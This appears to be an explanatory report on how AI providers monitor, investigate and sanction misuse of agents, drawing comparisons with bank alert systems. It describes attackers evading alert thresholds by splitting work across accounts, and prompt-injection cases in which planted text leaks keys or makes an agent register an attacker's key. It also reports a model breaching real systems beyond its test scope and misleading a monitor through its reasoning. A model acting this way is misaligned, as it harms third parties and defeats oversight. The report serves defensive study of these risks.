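| 1% | 4,300 | 17% | 2,900 |
| 10% | 36,400 | 2% | 27,000 |
| 28% | 100,700 | 0.7% | 75,000 |

Two language models reading the same sessions could easily make the same errors. A check that uses different evidence, such as payment records or what the provider learned when it vetted the customer, is more likely to clear accounts that Magnet wrongly flagged. Providers can measure how often the second check repeats Magnet's errors by running it on accounts that Magnet flagged and reviewers then cleared.

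### Security researchers and biologists

The checks are most likely to agree on a false alarm when a person's lawful work resembles an attack. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own networks, scan for weaknesses and write exploits. Biologists who study dangerous viruses ask about the same pathogens as someone planning to release one.

A warning sign is useful only if offenders show it more often than honest customers do. Suppose 90% of attackers scan other people's networks, compared with 1% of ordinary customers and 80% of penetration testers. A scan then multiplies the odds that an account belongs to an attacker rather than an ordinary customer by 90, but it multiplies the odds of an attacker rather than a tester by only about 1.1. The network owner's permission would distinguish a tester from an attacker, but it may not appear in the log.

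An average error rate can hide how often the errors affect such people. Suppose one in ten of Magnet's false flags concerns someone doing lawful security or biology work, and the second check wrongly confirms 30% of those flags but only 1% of the other false flags. Reviewers would get about 14,600 cases. Nearly three-quarters would concern these professionals, and fewer than one in 20 would be real misuse.

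OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that an automated check may delay or withhold a response, and that a notice about this does not mean the company has found a violation. It suggests trying again with a narrower request that focuses on defence or safety and omits unnecessary exploit details or laboratory procedures. Customers whose legitimate work is repeatedly blocked can contact support.

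This advice should help a programmer who wants to fix a flaw, but it helps much less if the programmer has to prove that the flaw can be exploited, or if a biologist needs the procedure itself. A false alarm about one request is a nuisance, but it does more damage if the provider adds it to the account's history.

Raising the threshold for everyone would spare professionals whose legitimate work triggers alerts, but it would also let more attackers through. It is better to raise it only for customers whose work the provider has verified, and only for activities their work explains. For example, a verified security firm could scan networks without raising an alert, but questions about growing a virus would count against it as they would against any other customer. Researchers without an employer or a recognised credential would still face the ordinary threshold, so the people least able to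 prove what they do would get most of the remaining false alarms.

### Weighing false alarms against missed misuse

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the probability that someone is misusing a flagged account. C_false is the harm from acting against a legitimate customer, and C_miss is the harm from leaving real misuse alone. In the simplest case, acting stops the misuse completely and a correct decision does no harm.

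If the provider acts, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. If it does nothing, its expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss.

Adding *p* × C_false to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule: act when

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

To see how this works, suppose that delaying an honest customer costs 1 unit and wrongly banning one costs 50. A missed spam campaign costs 100 units, and a missed attack on a hospital costs 10,000. The rule then gives these thresholds:

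| Action | Spam campaign | Attack on a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 1% | 0.01% |
| Ban | 33% | 0.5% |

A ban needs a higher probability of misuse than a delay because it does more damage to an innocent customer, who may lose access to work or a tool that their business depends on. Severe harms justify a lower threshold because preventing one disaster is worth many false alarms.

In the earlier example, the probability of misuse was about 0.2% for accounts that Magnet flagged and 17% for those that also failed the second check. If the suspected misuse were spam, a flag from Magnet would not justify even a delay, and failing the second check would justify a delay but not a ban. If it were an attack on a hospital, the rule would support delaying all 358,000 flagged accounts and banning everyone who failed the second check, even though five out of six of those bans would be wrong.

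That result seems unacceptable. It arises because the rule compares a ban only with doing nothing, when a provider can also pause an account while a person reviews it. If a pause does 1 unit of harm to an innocent customer and prevents 99% of the harm to the hospital, a ban prevents only another 100 units of harm and does another 49 to the innocent customer. The ban is then justified only if the probability of misuse is at least 49 / (49 + 100), or about 33%, the same as for spam. Severe harm is therefore a strong reason to pause an account on weak evidence, but a much weaker reason to ban it before anyone has investigated.

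A ban also prevents less harm if the offender can quickly return with another account, which raises the threshold further.

The rule requires a probability of misuse, but a monitor's score usually isn't one. The monitors in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* rate suspicion from 1 to 10, but a rating of 8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of misuse. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OCBC, a bank in Singapore, uses a common remedy called Platt scaling, which fits a curve to cases with known outcomes to convert scores into probabilities. The share of misuse among those cases must be realistic, because a curve fitted to a test set that is half attacks would greatly overstate the danger among ordinary customers.

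It is even harder to agree on how bad each kind of error is. An AI provider loses money when it drives away honest customers, but strangers bear most of the harm when it misses an attacker. A provider that followed its financial interest would therefore tend to set the threshold too high. American banks have the opposite incentive. In *Testimony of John Court* (2026), Court told Congress that banks report too much because they face penalties for leaving something out. Court represents the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, but the incentive is plausible.

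### Alert figures from banks

Banks' experience confirms that few alerts lead to a follow-up from law enforcement. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* reports a 2018 survey of 19 large American banks. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that tracked follow-ups from law enforcement, a median of 4% of reports prompted one. At these rates, 10,000 alerts would lead to roughly 400 reports and 16 follow-ups.

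The true share of alerts that became reports was probably lower, because, as FinCEN points out, the survey counted only money-laundering alerts while the reports also covered fraud. FinCEN also quotes the survey's finding that banks filed a report on 42% of the alerts they had turned into cases. Combined with the other totals, this suggests that staff dismissed about nine in ten alerts at the first review. Banks were already screening in two stages, but people did much of the work that a provider might give to a second model.

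People often say that 90% to 95% of banks' alerts are false positives. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper on Columbia University's website, gives that range as an average, and a footnote in McKinsey's *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* (2020) puts the share above 90% at most banks. Redhead (2021), in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, found that such numbers rest largely on publications by consultancies, including PwC, EY, Bain and McKinsey, and on what people in the industry say. The published estimates and Redhead's own interviews together suggest a range of about 70% to 95%, and the interviewees most often said 80% to 90%. The popular figure is therefore at the high end of a poorly measured range.

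Another weakness is the banks' definition of a false positive. Redhead explains that banks count an alert as a false positive when investigators judge it neither unusual nor suspicious. The count therefore includes launderers whom investigators wrongly cleared. Banks seldom find out whether the investigators were right, because a launderer has no reason to complain and the police give little feedback. The 90% to 95% figure is reasonable evidence that banks dismiss most alerts, but weak evidence of how many of the dismissed customers were innocent.

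The share of alerts that become reports also varies widely. Redhead gives a usual range of 2% to 10%, but cites an EY survey with 14% for retail banking and 0.2% for capital markets. When bank staff raise the alert themselves, the share is an estimated 50% to 60%, probably because they have already considered the obvious innocent explanations.

OCBC's newer system shows that software can do much better. Zhang and colleagues designed it to find money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. Each week it scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases, and analysts can investigate about 100 of them. In live use, analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules. Monthly alerts also rose from 211 to 302, so confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 130 to 270 a month.

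An AI provider would struggle to match this. OCBC's model uses 280 features of customers' behaviour and history, including past police orders and dealings with people already named in suspicious transaction reports. It learned partly from cases in which the police had ordered the bank to seize funds, and AI providers rarely get outside confirmation of that kind. The bank's results imply that the system wrongly flags about 0.03% of the cases it scores, less than a hundredth of Magnet's estimated rate. Even at that rate, screening 10 million accounts would produce about 3,000 false flags, four times the number of offenders that Magnet would catch.

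The 2018 survey is old, and the rules have started to change. Congress passed the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 to move banks towards more useful reporting, but Court complains that for several years regulators adopted no rules to carry it out. The Treasury has since proposed, for the second time, a rule that would let banks concentrate on higher risks. In October 2025 FinCEN clarified that banks do not have to document a decision not to report. If examiners accept this, banks could save the 25 minutes per case that FinCEN had earlier estimated.

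### When staff numbers set the threshold

OCBC chose the threshold that best balanced precision and recall on its test data, and the resulting queue was small enough for its analysts to handle. From 2009 to 2014, U.S. Bank instead started with the number of reviewers it had and raised the threshold until they could keep up, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*.

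The bank capped the number of alerts based on its staffing levels and hid this from its regulator. When it tested some of the transactions that fell outside the cap, it regularly found that it should have reported more than 25% of them, and sometimes as many as 80%, so it ended the tests. In February 2018 its parent company agreed to pay $528 million to resolve criminal charges.

When the bank re-examined six months of activity, it found another 24,179 alerts and filed 2,121 reports. That is about 9% of the alerts, more than twice the share in the 2017 figures from other banks. The alerts hidden by the cap were evidently at least as useful as the ones banks normally read.

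No comparable law stops an AI provider from doing the same thing. Limited staff is a good reason to add a second check or to read the most dangerous cases first, but not to treat every account below the cut-off as safe. A provider that reviews a sample of those accounts will at least know what it is missing.

Trying to catch everything is the opposite mistake. The Wolfsberg Group's *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, warns that a system designed to reproduce every past report is likely to be ineffective. It also criticises using the ratio of reports to alerts to measure success, because that ratio doesn't show whether the reports were useful. For an AI provider, one alert that stops an attack on a hospital may be worth more than hundreds that correctly identify spammers.

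### Thresholds that offenders can learn

People can stay below a threshold if they know where it is. American banks' thresholds are public. They are $10,000 for cash reports and, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, $5,000 for reports of suspicious transactions. Banks therefore also look for structuring, which means splitting up cash to stay below the reporting threshold. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, structuring accounted for 18% of alerts at the banks that recorded the type. Looking for it has also caught innocent people whose deposits happened to be just under $10,000, and FinCEN's 2025 guidance says that activity near the threshold does not by itself require a report.

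Offenders can work out an AI provider's alert threshold even if the provider keeps it secret. If Magnet flags accounts at three capabilities out of four, an attacker who knows this can split the four evenly between two accounts. Otherwise, the attacker can try different combinations on cheap accounts and see which accounts the provider bans. Quick, specific responses from the provider make this easier. OpenAI's notice about an additional check is fair to honest customers because it explains a slow answer, but attackers can also learn from it that their request attracted attention.

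Attackers learn less from testing the threshold if the provider waits before banning an account and acts on several accounts at once. Waiting is reasonable for spam but dangerous when an agent is already inside a victim's network. The provider can also vary the threshold or review a random sample of accounts below it. If it randomly reviews 1% of these accounts, an attacker who spreads the work across 50 of them has about a 39% chance of having at least one reviewed, though the reviewer may find nothing suspicious in that account's share of the work.

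The sample needs to reach well below the threshold. Banks often lower a threshold by about 10% to see what they have missed, but the Wolfsberg Group thinks such small changes are unlikely to improve detection much. An attacker who knows the threshold could stay further below it.

Secrecy also hurts honest customers, who can't avoid a limit they don't know about. A provider can reduce this problem by publishing clear rules about what is forbidden and keeping only the scores and cut-offs secret. A penetration tester, for example, needs to know whether the provider allows scanning a client's network, but not how many scans will trigger a review.

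## Investigating an alert

After an alert, someone has to find out what happened and who was responsible. With an agent, it can be harder to establish who was responsible than what happened, because the account holder may not know what the agent did.

### From an alert to a finding

The sequence that Anthropic publishes (detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen) gives the order of the work but little detail. OpenAI describes its human reviewers' work more fully, though mainly for threats of violence. Together with the companies' published cases, these descriptions suggest six steps:

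1. Triage. Reviewers decide which alerts to open first. At OpenAI they can dismiss an alert, give it a lower priority or send it for closer review.
2. Read the activity in context. OpenAI's reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern over time.
3. Look for linked accounts.
4. Check outside evidence, such as websites, social media posts and reports from victims.
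5. Decide. In potentially serious cases, OpenAI assesses the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
6. Record the reasons for the decision.

The provider also has to preserve the evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. The full text in the model's context is usually lost when the request ends, unless someone logged it. A document store that the agent searched may have changed by the next day. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested their method on a body of real investigations, but a provider that deletes logs after 30 days would be wise to copy an account's records as soon as it opens a case.

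Banks can investigate more slowly. FinCEN (2025) gives them 30 days from first detecting the relevant facts to file a suspicious activity report, and up to 60 if they can't identify a suspect. Anthropic reports that a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to leak it, took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations' systems in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. An investigator in such a case may have to pause the account after the second step and finish the remaining steps later.

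### A tip from WhatsApp

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI banned a network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Cambodia and probably operated in or around Poipet, a city that public reporting has linked to scam compounds. The users wrote messages for fake dating profiles, made images of forged passports and legal notices, and posed as police officers demanding fines.

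Many of these requests would look innocent on their own, since an honest couple might also ask ChatGPT to translate an affectionate message. WhatsApp can more easily notice that one account is contacting many strangers, or that the recipients are reporting it, while OpenAI can see the scammers preparing the messages.

A good tip also makes other signs more convincing. In the earlier example, people were misusing one account in 10,000, and only about 0.2% of Magnet's flags were correct. If people were misusing one in ten of the accounts linked to a tip, and Magnet performed equally well on them, about 70% of its flags would be correct.

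Tips can be wrong, so the provider still needs its own evidence. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic a tip about an account producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The project's reporting also confirmed the identities of the people involved. That confirmation is useful, but it would be stronger from a source that had no part in starting the case.

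Even a successful investigation may leave the amount of harm uncertain. OpenAI estimated from the scammers' messages that the Cambodian network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Some users mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses.

### Linked accounts and outside evidence

Anthropic connected about 70 supposedly independent news websites to a single account because the sites shared hosting behind one deployment. Their domains were registered from France within ten weeks. Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, but could not confirm who had paid for the articles. Some articles seemed to serve a customer with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. An investigator can therefore be confident about the account and the company that ran it without knowing who ordered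 the work.

An AI provider usually cannot track posts written with its models after a customer publishes them, so investigators have to look for evidence elsewhere. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the company banned ChatGPT accounts that wrote posts for X attacking American tariffs and technology policy. Other accounts on X falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company could not use its logs to link them to the banned users.

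OpenAI used public posts instead. Accounts making the false claims had reposted something one of the banned users had generated. Accounts from both groups had also quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other, and all the accounts quoting it were new, with few or no followers. OpenAI concluded that the two groups were likely part of one network. It had also found images in common with an earlier Chinese operation, but judged this not enough to establish a connection.

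OpenAI was investigating accusations against itself, so it had an interest in finding that a hostile network was behind them. Its case is more credible because it published screenshots of the posts and said which links it could not establish. X also appears to have suspended the accounts independently, which supports the finding that they were fake but does not show who ran them.

### The case file

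Banks must explain their suspicions in writing when they file a suspicious activity report, but they don't have to document a decision not to file. FinCEN had encouraged this documentation since 2006 without requiring it, but in practice the expectation grew. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* quotes a Treasury official acknowledging banks' complaint that these records had become "increasingly onerous". FinCEN now says that a short statement is usually enough for banks that choose to keep a record, with more explanation in complex cases.

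A short note is probably more useful to an AI provider than to a bank, because the provider may delete the underlying text within weeks. If the account triggers another alert in three months, the note may be all that remains of the first investigation. It could read: "Scanned 40 addresses on 12 March. All belong to a client whose contract we have checked. Reopen if the account scans anything else." A note like this takes a minute to write and gives the next reviewer a specific fact to check.

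Notes about cleared alerts can also harm innocent customers. A reviewer who finds three such notes may suspect the account, even though three colleagues found nothing wrong. The provider should record the innocent explanation as prominently as the alert, leave out private text and delete the note after a fixed period.

### User, thief, planted text or model

When a bank investigates a transfer, it asks whether the customer or an impostor made it. When an AI agent took the action, text on a web page may also have redirected the agent, or the model may have gone wrong by itself. The evidence and the right response differ in each case.

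| Who or what caused the harm | Evidence that points to it | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| The account holder | The holder's requests call for the harmful act, and the activity fits the holder's usual devices and habits | Restrict or ban the holder |
| A thief with the holder's key | New targets, tools, language or network addresses appear while the holder's normal traffic continues | Cancel the key, warn the holder and ban the thief's own accounts |
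| Planted text | The harmful steps begin after the agent reads outside material, and the user's task does not require them | Stop the agent, warn the customer and block the source |
| The model | Neither the user nor outside text called for the harmful step, and the model repeats it in re-runs | Stop the agent, tell the victims and fix the model or its safeguards |

Identifying an agent's owner doesn't show whether the owner meant harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing agents with canaries, which are distinctive pieces of text that the company behind the agent can recognise. The paper distinguishes malicious operators from those who mean no harm but whose agents cause damage by accident. Even someone who acted deliberately may have had little choice. Some of the Cambodian accounts contained records of workers' debts and fines, and conversations about detention and escape, so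 OpenAI warns that people who run scams can also be victims. A ban is still necessary to stop the fraud, but it doesn't prove that the user took part willingly.

#### Stolen keys

Anthropic reports that the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys during several intrusions. They used one for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity platform and continue attacking a non-profit. One operator also kept working on a shop for stolen payment-card details that posed as a French police website. Banning the key's owner would not have stopped the attackers, who had stolen other keys.

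The attackers had moved their existing work onto the stolen keys, so the same targets, tools or saved instructions may have appeared earlier on an account the attackers opened themselves. An investigator who searches for these across accounts could identify both the attackers and the victim.

None of this rules out a dishonest employee of the key's owner, or an owner who falsely reports a theft. The owner's records may settle the matter by showing who had access to the key and whether someone broke into the system where it was stored, but the provider usually has to ask for them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that investigators base their stated confidence in each finding on the evidence they could obtain, which seems especially sensible here.

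#### Planted text

Anthropic also describes a criminal who planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, causing it to disclose the keys it held for several AI providers. An investigator who saw only the log could conclude that the vendor's own software had stolen the keys.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that an ordinary log may show that an agent opened a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. *AttriGuard* (2026) suggests asking whether the user's task would still justify the action if outside material could supply facts and details but not give the agent new directions.

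Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, apply a similar idea after an incident. In their example, a user asks an agent to download some software and upload it to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Text planted on the download page makes the agent register an attacker's access key and then clear its own memory. AgentTracer investigates in four steps:

1. It starts from the suspicious action, here the clearing of the memory, and goes back to the user's most recent request.
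2. It uses the agent's written reasoning to work out which results led to which later actions.
3. It compares each action with the request, checking what the agent did, what it did it to and whether it stayed within the user's limits.
4. It follows the actions that don't fit back to the outside text that prompted them.

AgentTracer found where the planted text entered in about 94% of test attacks, even though the researchers had mixed the attack logs with 9,000 ordinary tool calls. But it needs records of both the agent's reasoning and its actions, and a provider may not have kept either.

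It also assumes that the attacker and the user are different people. A dishonest customer could plant the text on a page they control, send the agent there and claim to be the victim. To check that claim, an investigator would need to know who owns the page, how the agent reached it and whether other customers' agents have encountered the same text.

An investigation can wrongly blame the model as well as an innocent customer. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) found that a log-based method identified the model as the cause in all 64 cases where the real cause was a document planted in the agents' shared memory.

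#### When the model is responsible

In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. It said the models had been told to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The earliest intrusions dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed them, so a provider that waits for victims to complain would have missed these cases.

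Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and revised this view, saying it had relied too much on what Claude claimed to believe. It now also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness.

For the new assessment, investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so after only 1% of its actions. Investigators also re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model said so from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either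 way. It abandoned its original route only when the log included an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet.

Each method has weaknesses. Mythos 5 was twice as likely to admit possible harm when investigators described its answer as a private note, so questioning a model doesn't reliably reveal what it believed. Re-runs can't reproduce the original conditions exactly, and tools for reading a model's internal activity can produce false explanations. Anthropic's conclusion is more convincing because the re-runs tested the model's actions as well as its statements.

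The configuration error and the instruction to attack something both still mattered. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which a British government institute had allowed internet access on purpose. A configuration error therefore can't explain the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations.

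Banning an account would not have addressed any of this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) instead describes plans for an independent review and changes to the company's practices. If a customer's agent behaved this way after an ordinary request, the provider would also need to fix its product, and might have to suspend the agent in the meantime.

### What 832 banned accounts show

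Investigations also provide data about misuse in general. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, so the sample is not random even of the banned accounts.

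Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of ratings for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible impact. Adding the ratings keeps an account with working malware but no known victim from scoring zero, as it could under the many risk formulas that multiply such factors. The total measures how concerning the case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

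Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) sought help developing malware. Including other offensive tooling raises the count to 574 (69%). Only 54 used the model for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall.

The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). One espionage group scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. Reviewers should therefore prioritize signs that an agent is operating inside a victim's network over long lists of suspicious requests. The reasoning is partly circular, however, because the score gives techniques such as lateral movement some of its highest weights.

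The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think that attackers are doing more dangerous work, but accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. There were about 0.5 higher-risk accounts for every low-risk one in the first half, and about 1.28 in the second. If the mix of offenders had not changed, higher-risk accounts would have had to become about 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk ones. That is a large change for one year, but it is possible because the company was improving its detection of serious attackers.

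The study can't show how common misuse is, because it has no figures for the accounts Anthropic didn't catch. It probably misses the most careful attackers, along with those whose activity was too vague to classify. Malware may be prominent partly because it is easy to recognise. A port scan could be part of someone's job, but a program that steals passwords and hides from antivirus software needs much less interpretation.

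### Reviewers and AI investigators

The published cases called for very different skills. Investigators had to recognise vocabulary typical of Chinese police work, connect websites through their hosting, and analyse malware of the kind the Russian group GTG-20006 used. Few people can do all of this, so a provider needs specialists and a way to send each case to the right one.

The work can also be distressing. Anyone who reviewed the Cambodian accounts may have had to read about trafficking and detention, and OpenAI's reviewers also assess people who may be planning violence. OpenAI describes the reviewers' training and the limits on what they can access, but not their caseloads or any support they receive. Caseloads and support could both affect accuracy, since a tired reviewer may dismiss a real threat or see one where there is none.

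AI can do much of the reading. After its July report, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. If human reviewers had spent 20 minutes on each flagged transcript, the time FinCEN allows for a bank's decision on a case, the work would have taken about 1,700 of them a full year.

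But in Anthropic's earlier, smaller search, the AI agent used to find relevant transcripts missed a set that included the fourth incident. The company found those transcripts only while gathering material for outside investigators. One of its newer monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the targets were simulated. An AI investigator should therefore examine an agent's actions before reading its explanation of them.

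An AI investigator can also reach the right answer without the evidence for it. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked two models to work out which records an agent had relied on in simulated banking tasks. The agent had cited its sources with labels such as "in-3", and the researchers sometimes withheld the table showing which record each label meant. In 28 cases the question couldn't be answered without the table, but Anthropic's Sonnet gave a definite answer in 26 of them and happened to be right in 22.

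Sonnet's answers would have impressed a reviewer who checked only whether they were correct. In an enforcement case, an AI investigator with the same habit could state that an instruction came from the user when the log doesn't show its source. Both models did better with the table, so Yun and colleagues recommend preserving the links between records as well as the records. Before banning someone based on an AI-written case summary, a reviewer should be able to trace each important claim to the entry that supports it.

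## Choosing a sanction

A provider can respond to misuse of an AI agent with a ban, the best-known penalty, but most of its options are milder, and it can reverse most of those if it was wrong. The choice of measure, and the evidence needed to justify it, depend on how much harm the measure would prevent and how much it would do to an innocent customer.

### From an added check to a ban

The table runs roughly from the mildest measure to the harshest.

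| Measure | What it prevents | Cost to an innocent customer | Can the provider undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added check | Harm that a closer look would catch | A short wait, and software examines more of their work | Yes |
| Delay | Attacks that depend on speed | Slow answers, and automated jobs that time out | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Warning | Careless or curious misuse | Worry, and avoiding lawful work if the warning is vague | Yes, by withdrawing it |
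| Refused request | The step the model would have helped with | Rewording the request or starting the session again | Yes |
| Tools or network access removed | Actions in the outside world | Automated work stops | Yes |
| Human confirmation required | Planted instructions and the agent's own mistakes | The agent waits until someone is free | Yes |
| Weaker model | Tasks that only the stronger model can do | Worse results, sometimes on unrelated work too | Yes |
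| Temporary suspension | All use of the account for a time | Stopped work and missed deadlines | Access, but not the deadlines |
| Ban | All further use of the account | Loss of a tool that a job or business may depend on | Partly, by restoring the account |
| Ban of linked accounts | An easy return through accounts the provider knows about | The same loss for relatives or colleagues | Partly, one account at a time |

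Which sanctions are most severe depends on the customer. A shop whose agents process orders overnight may lose more from an hour without network access than from a week with a weaker model.

Requiring human confirmation makes sense as a sanction only if someone other than the user does the approving, such as the customer's security team. OpenAI advises businesses whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to check each proposed tool call against the approved scope and pause risky ones for a person to approve. If no reviewer is available, the agent should not proceed. This is good protection against an agent that strays from its task, but a malicious user will click "approve".

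Removing an agent's tools seems to be an underused sanction. Without a terminal or a browser, an agent can still explain a software flaw, but it can't scan a stranger's server. The penalties that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish don't include removing tools. One reason may be that many API customers run the tools on their own computers, where the provider can't switch them off. The provider could still stop the model from calling them.

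Even a refusal can be more disruptive than it appears. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes security researchers who tried to resume their work in Claude and got the same error each time. Something earlier in the conversation had triggered the block, so even a simple follow-up message failed, and they had to start a new session. With an agent, starting over can erase hours of accumulated context.

### OpenAI's penalties for API customers

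OpenAI introduced its published set of API penalties with GPT-5, to stop people from obtaining hazardous information. One set applies to the individual end users of a business's product:

- OpenAI may delay a streamed answer while it runs more checks. If the request passes, the answer begins to appear. If it fails, the request stops and the user sees none of the answer.
- If OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the user's safety identifier, the code that tells one end user from another. Every later GPT-5 request with that code returns an error. OpenAI currently uses these blocks for suspicious biology or chemistry activity.

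The other set applies to the organisation that holds the account:

- If its requests repeatedly reach high-risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email.
- If such requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5.
- Repeated violations can cost the whole organisation its access.

OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so the penalty that affects the fewest people is also the hardest to reverse. A business could work around this by giving a wrongly blocked user a new identifier, but a user who was rightly blocked would want one too, so the business would have to tell them apart.

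OpenAI has separate cybersecurity rules for the API models it rates as most capable in that field. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the model. If the organisation sends safety identifiers, OpenAI may, after human review and warnings, cut off only the user concerned. A customer who thinks this is a mistake can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends.

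Under the general rules, a warned organisation usually has a week to find the source of the problem before it loses access to the model. Under the cyber rules, the customer loses access for a week, with no grace period first. Suspending access first is better when an attack is in progress, since an agent can do a great deal of damage in a week.

OpenAI has used a weaker model as a penalty in Codex, its coding agent. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a system that sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyber tasks. After repeated flags, the system sent all of the account's requests to GPT-5.2 until the user gained trusted access or the restriction expired. Vaughan also counts dozens of reported false positives from ordinary development work. A wrongly flagged developer could keep working, but repeated flags about security tasks would have made the agent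 worse at everything else.

### Ended chats and paused accounts

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation by itself when the user seems preoccupied with violence or with badly hurting someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Parents with linked accounts already get an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and the company is working on alerts for pauses.

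Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement doesn't define the warning signs or say how many chats were ended or accounts paused. Readers therefore can't tell how often the system will stop a novelist writing a murder scene.

The novelist can start another chat. Someone in real distress may lose more, because the conversation could have calmed them or persuaded them to seek help. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* also announced measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. The same combination seems right for violence, because a pause alone gives OpenAI's staff time to look at the case, but the person can open a different chatbot.

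### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic also starts with warnings. For API customers, it bases them on thresholds of harmful behaviour across the whole API account, so a few bad users can trigger a warning for an entire business. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, people who repeatedly break the rules may temporarily get more sensitive safety filters, which the company removes after a period with few or no violations. This penalty is attractive because customers can still do most of their ordinary work, and those who behave well can have it lifted without having to appeal.

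Anthropic also uses weaker models, but for one conversation rather than the whole account. When its classifiers block a request to Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, an Opus model may answer instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says the customer sees a notice, and Opus handles the rest of the conversation unless the customer switches back. The checks also cover web pages and files that the model reads, so text the customer didn't write can cause the switch.

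Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model has produced any output, in order to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It doesn't charge for early blocks in other categories, such as cybersecurity, where false positives are more common. An attacker who sends thousands of variations of a prompt therefore pays far more than an honest biologist who is blocked a few times. Charging is a sensible way to discourage repeated attempts, provided that the false positive rate really is low.

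According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year, or about 63,000 a day. People can't have investigated more than a small fraction of these. Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons such as signing up from an unsupported country, so the total is a poor measure of how many people used Claude to do harm. Customers on its consumer plans can still log in after a ban to delete their account or export their data, with some restrictions, so a wrongful ban need not destroy their work.

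OpenAI describes bans as rarer on its services for individuals. It says it typically warns the user or blocks the response, and bans people for egregious behaviour in very limited circumstances.

According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company may first email a Gemini API customer to understand what they are doing and help them comply. It may then limit their use, suspend them temporarily or, as a last resort for serious violations, close the account. Asking first works well when the activity has an innocent explanation that isn't in the log, but it would warn a real attacker.

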